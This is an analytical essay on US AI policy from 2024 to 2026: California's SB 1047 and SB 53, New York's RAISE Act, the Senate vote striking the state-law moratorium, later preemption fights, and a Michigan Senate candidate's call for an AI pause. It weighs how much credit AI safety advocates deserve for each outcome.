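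Astral Codex Ten rejects this explanation, since neither side had asked for stricter rules on small models. It suggests Newsom was listening to technology investors such as Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021. That is possible, but the account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill and offers no direct evidence. Newsom could also have vetoed the bill because leading Democrats and some of the state's largest companies had publicly asked him to.

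Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Sneha Revanur of Encode argues in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that SB 1047 had to fail for SB 53 to succeed. Her argument has some merit. Newsom had said in 2024 that he wanted AI safety rules and had appointed experts to advise on them, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Vetoing a milder bill the following year would have been awkward. But SB 53 was also easier to sign because it required much less of companies.

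| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025 |
| Main duties of the largest developers | Submit safety plans to the attorney general; be able to shut down models they control | Publish assessments of catastrophic risk; report critical safety incidents | Publish a safety framework every year; disclose serious incidents within 72 hours |
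| Enforcement | Liability if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety | Civil fines; protection for whistleblowers | Civil fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The SB 1047 column is based on the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The information on the New York fines comes from The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's*.

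Revanur concedes that many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily before SB 53. She thinks the real gain is that California now has officials who know how to regulate AI and could act quickly if Congress does not. The law also stops a company from quietly dropping its safety plan when competition gets tougher. Nobody has yet shown that a company has made a model safer because of SB 53, which took effect only in January 2026.

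California would probably not have passed SB 53 in 2025 without Wiener and the groups that helped him. The AI bills that Newsom signed in 2024 were less ambitious, and a court soon blocked one of them, a ban on deepfakes. Electoral work can't explain SB 53, because Wiener announced his campaign for Congress more than three weeks after Newsom signed it. The advocates helped draft the first bill, found allies for it and tried again after Newsom vetoed it.

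### The RAISE Act in New York

Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and both chambers passed it in June by large bipartisan majorities. Bores had not yet announced his campaign for Congress, and the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, didn't exist. AI safety donors' contributions to that campaign and the super PAC's spending therefore can't have affected those votes.

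By the time Governor Kathy Hochul decided on the bill, Bores was running for Congress and Leading the Future had promised to defeat him. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. Hochul signed the bill eight days later, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law.

The agreement lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The original bill had also required an outside safety review before a company released a new model, according to Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?*, but the final law does not. The bill passed before the electoral fight began and became weaker during it, but the fight may not have caused the changes. Hochul had a practical reason to want them, since companies would find it easier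 to follow similar rules in both states.

The industry's push for preemption may have helped the bill. A political consultant quoted in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* said the proposed moratorium had made it harder for national Democrats to oppose any AI regulation. Supporters had feared that New York's two US senators would ask Hochul to veto the bill, much as Pelosi had opposed SB 1047, but neither senator had taken a position by the end of June.

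Revanur expects each state's law to make the next one easier, and points out that Illinois passed a requirement for third-party audits, which California had left out. Legislation since then gives her view some support. IAPP reports that on 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on independent checks. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither bill contains the shutdown requirement from SB 1047.

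### How the Senate removed the moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by one vote. The bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which many members had not noticed. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she would have voted against the bill if she had known about the moratorium.

Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, but every provision has to affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. On the last weekend of June, he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had been the moratorium's loudest critic in her party, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and artists. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night. Shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99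 to 1 to adopt her amendment striking the whole provision (*Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*, vote 363), with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

The contest was much closer than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. If all 47 Democrats and independents voted to strike the moratorium, they needed four Republicans to join them. During the final night, one reporter counted three likely Republican votes, which would have produced a tie and left the moratorium in place. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported Cruz's claim that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck to it. Cruz had an obvious reason to say so, but Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also thought it had looked as if it might survive just hours earlier.

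Neil Chilson, who supported the moratorium, said the vote was lopsided because Republican leaders wanted a 100-to-0 result to reunite their party before the vote on the whole bill. He said the moratorium's opponents should adjust their expectations because this had been "a really close win". Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the leaders knew they had lost, and Republicans had nothing to gain from voting for a measure that was going to fail. The recorded vote therefore doesn't show how many senators would oppose preemption if their votes could change the outcome.

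### Whether a dozen activists defeated it

The founder of the George Washington University group repeated the claim that about a dozen AI safety activists had stopped the moratorium. AI safety organisations certainly lobbied against it. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, had hired Jason Van Beek, who spent two decades as a senior Senate aide after working on majority leader John Thune's 2004 campaign. Two other groups that want AI safeguards, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network, also worked with Republicans. But they had a great deal of company:

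- **State officials:** 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, and more than 260 state lawmakers, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*.
- **Child-safety advocates:** Common Sense Media and a group of bereaved parents, including Megan Garcia, who is suing the maker of a chatbot over her son's suicide.
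- **The music industry:** Nashville musicians and companies that had won a Tennessee law against AI copies of artists' voices.
- **Populist Republicans:** Senator Josh Hawley, Greene and Steve Bannon.
- **Other organisations:** more than 140 groups organised by Demand Progress, a technology policy nonprofit. The Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed the moratorium, according to San Jose Inside's *California AI Rules Safe after Senate Strips Moratorium from Budget Bill*.

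The result depended on Blackburn, whose reasons are fairly well documented. She said the moratorium would let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators and conservatives". Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that after she made her deal with Cruz, advocacy groups argued that a loophole would strip Tennessee of its protections for children and artists. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* adds that Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. Neither account reports that an AI safety activist changed her mind.

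A commentator who worries mainly about catastrophic risk reached a similar conclusion in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*. He argued that all the important opposition came from Republicans and that hardly anyone mentioned catastrophe. Greene was one exception, saying she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines". But most of the opposition concerned children, copyright, states' rights and distrust of technology companies.

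The claim is therefore wrong as people usually state it, but a weaker version could be true. When a provision fails by a vote or so, several groups may each have been necessary to defeat it, possibly including a few lobbyists who brought the right people together or spotted a loophole. By the same reasoning, the governors, the parents or Bannon would deserve as much credit. Nobody has published evidence that would settle whether the lobbyists were necessary.

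The founder also overstated what would have happened if the moratorium had survived. In its final form, it applied only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal money. Any state that took this money risked its share of a broadband fund worth more than $42 billion. Obsolete notes that Montana's share of the broadband fund equalled 22% of its budget, while New York's equalled 0.3%. New York could easily have refused the new money and kept the RAISE Act, and California might well have done the same. The moratorium would probably have stopped more laws in poorer, more rural states.

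### Congress's record since then

Supporters of preemption tried again in autumn 2025 to pass it in the annual defence bill. House majority leader Steve Scalise announced in December that the bill would not include preemption. Chris MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *AI law preemption dropped from NDAA*, that parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers had opposed the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* listed AI safety advocates in a coalition with child-safety groups, Bannon's wing of the Republican Party and the left.

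This coalition has been good at blocking bills, but passing one is much harder. Opponents of the moratorium only had to agree that it was bad, and each could give a different reason. To pass a federal safety law, they would have to agree on a text and would usually need 60 votes in the Senate. The July 2025 fight was unusual because the moratorium's supporters needed only a simple majority. Supporters of preemption may never have such an easy route again, which makes their July defeat more important than the one in December.

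In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would create federal AI rules and preempt state laws for three years. An AI safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The original proposal would have preempted state laws for ten years without creating federal rules. The two earlier defeats may explain the change, since Scalise and Cruz had twice failed to pass preemption without a federal standard. But Obernolte had already said in February 2025, before either defeat, that Congress couldn't "preempt something with nothing".

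Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the AI industry by September 2026. In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* described AI legislation as stalled "along with nearly everything else". OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, but general gridlock could by itself explain the lack of a law.

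Congress has passed at least one law on a harm from AI, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which targets intimate deepfakes shared without the victim's consent. It had support from both parties and from Melania Trump. But by early December 2026, Congress had still not set a federal safety standard for frontier models. Athena Smith and two colleagues wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the election "could bring" one.

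### What changed in 2026

Politicians nevertheless talked about AI very differently in September 2026 than they had in the spring. The AI safety community had been briefing offices and funding candidates for months, which may have contributed to the change, but so may at least three other things that happened in the same period.

After the July cyberattack on Hugging Face, Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the attack, and a Senate subcommittee planned an investigation. Hawley gave the attack as his reason, and there is little reason to think he had another.

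On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Two days later, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. IAPP, citing the report, said Coxon's resignation was the main motivation for the talks. Cruz had led the campaign for the moratorium 14 months earlier. If the anonymous sources are right, one researcher's public resignation did more to bring Cruz into the negotiations than any of the community's election spending.

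Anger about data centres had started earlier and was also growing. It gave candidates a reason to criticise AI companies before most candidates had mentioned losing control of AI, and it helps explain why voters were ready to listen in September. But it can't explain why senators suddenly wanted a safety bill that week, since people had been complaining about electricity bills for months.

Coxon's resignation can't have prompted Senator Bernie Sanders to call for a pause in AI development, because he did so in August, before Coxon quit. Newsom signed California's two auditing bills the day after Coxon quit, but the legislature must already have passed them.

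Advocates may still have influenced how politicians responded to these events. The Pittsburgh coalition's founder got a longer meeting by following up on the Hugging Face attack. Sanders invited Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the attack, to brief senators. Representative Ted Lieu used the week of the resignation to repeat his call for a kill switch, which SB 1047 had required two years before. Politicians want to act in a crisis, and they are then likely to turn to proposals and experts they already know. The evidence for this kind of influence is suggestive at best, but it fits how the community's lobbyists describe their work.

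### Abdul El-Sayed's call for a pause

The Michigan Senate race shows how hard it is to assign credit. In the spring, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat and former county health director, mainly criticised data centres when he campaigned on AI. His rival Mallory McMorrow had closer ties to AI researchers. She had met people at AI companies and research institutions, who told her about existential risks, and Anthropic employees donated to her campaign. She proposed that outside experts or the government review frontier models before release, but called a moratorium "wholly irresponsible" because she saw AI as a global arms race.

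Early in the summer, El-Sayed released a plan for an agency, patterned on the Food and Drug Administration, that would evaluate AI models before release. The plan also called for public ownership of AI companies and for a majority of their board members to be elected or publicly appointed. He later won the nomination.

On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, El-Sayed said in a video that his own plan did not go far enough and called for a pause in advanced AI development. He told viewers that they had probably never heard of Coxon until that day (Common Dreams, *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*, 2026). He won the seat in November with 52.6% of the vote to Republican Mike Rogers's 45.4% (Associated Press, *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race*, 2026).

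After Coxon quit his research job and publicly explained why, El-Sayed changed his campaign position within a day and cited him. This is better evidence of influence than most lobbying campaigns can offer. Even so, El-Sayed may already have been ready to change his position. Sanders had campaigned with him in May, and El-Sayed had borrowed from Sanders's AI proposals before. Coxon's resignation may have given El-Sayed a good moment to join Sanders, who had backed a pause a month earlier.

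El-Sayed took the stronger position after watching the news. The community's usual methods do not explain the change, since its meetings and donations in this race went at least partly to McMorrow, who opposed a moratorium and lost.

El Sayed's victory doesn't show that voters wanted a pause either. He and Rogers fought mainly over healthcare, the economy and foreign policy, according to *Abdul el Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan race* (Chakraborty, 2026), and Democrats did well nationwide that night. The result shows at most that a candidate could call for a pause and still win a closely divided state in a very good year for his party.

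So far, El-Sayed has only stated a position. He could support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. If he cosponsors it, assigns his own staff to it or gives up another goal to advance it, his September video will look like a real commitment.

### Effects in the wrong direction

Engagement can also make good policy less likely. According to Obsolete, California's SB 1047 probably helped inspire the industry's push for preemption in a major way. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, while the state's legislature was considering the bill. In August 2025, two months after the RAISE Act passed, technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to two new super PACs.

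Much of this opposition would have come anyway. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200 state laws that the moratorium would probably have overridden, most of which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Companies facing so many laws had plenty of reason to lobby Congress. Still, Leading the Future did single out an AI safety legislator. That may have discouraged other legislators from writing bills, an effect that election results can't measure.

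The backlash also hurt the industry. Its attempt to ban all state rules on AI united people who agreed on little else. McMorrow found she could campaign against Leading the Future before it had spent anything in her race, because "telling people what the money is makes that money toxic".

Polarisation would be harder to undo. Vice President JD Vance has argued for preemption as a way to keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* calls this a sign of "creeping polarization", in which Republicans reflexively take the opposite side from Democrats. Calls for a pause could add to the polarisation, because the best-known politicians making them also want public ownership of AI companies. A Republican who would accept safety testing may reject that combination.

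AI safety hasn't become a partisan issue yet, at least not completely. The Republican senators Hawley, Cruz and Thune were all working on it in September 2026, and Republican governors had been among the moratorium's most useful opponents. Advocates who want to keep the issue bipartisan should probably present safety testing separately from plans to tax or nationalise the industry, even when the same politicians support both.

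Politicians and companies can adopt the language of AI safety without supporting the policies its advocates want. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and its president helped pay for the attacks on Bores. In September 2026, the company asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. It may have changed its mind, particularly after its own test led to the attack on Hugging Face. It may also prefer one mild federal law to several strict state ones.

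The text of a bill is better evidence of a change in policy than the speeches about it. Advocates can check whether anyone outside the company tests the model, what happens if the model fails, and whether the bill cancels stronger state laws. Newsom's record shows why it is worth waiting for this evidence. Many supporters of SB 1047 thought his 2024 veto message was an excuse, but he has since signed SB 53 and two bills on independent checks. He has not signed a shutdown requirement.

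### The strength of the evidence

| Case | Result | Evidence that AI safety advocates made a difference | Likeliest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Passed both chambers; vetoed | Strong for the bill's content and passage | Helped draft the bill and recruit supporters; made the later law easier to pass |
| SB 53, 2025 | Enacted | Strong, though partly from their own accounts | Kept working with Wiener after the veto; electoral work played no part |
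| RAISE Act, 2025 | Enacted after amendments | Moderate | Supported a legislator who already wanted the law; no sign that donations affected it |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025 | Removed, 99 to 1, after a close fight | Moderate that they helped; weak that they were decisive | One part of a large coalition in which Republicans had the most influence |
| Congress, up to December 2026 | Preemption blocked again; no federal safety standard | Moderate for blocking preemption; weak for the new interest in safety bills | Helped hold the coalition together; supplied experts and proposals after the summer's incidents |
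| El-Sayed's call for a pause, September 2026 | A stated position from a new senator | Strong for Coxon's resignation as the trigger; none for donations or lobbying | A researcher's public warning, which gave El-Sayed a reason to join Sanders |
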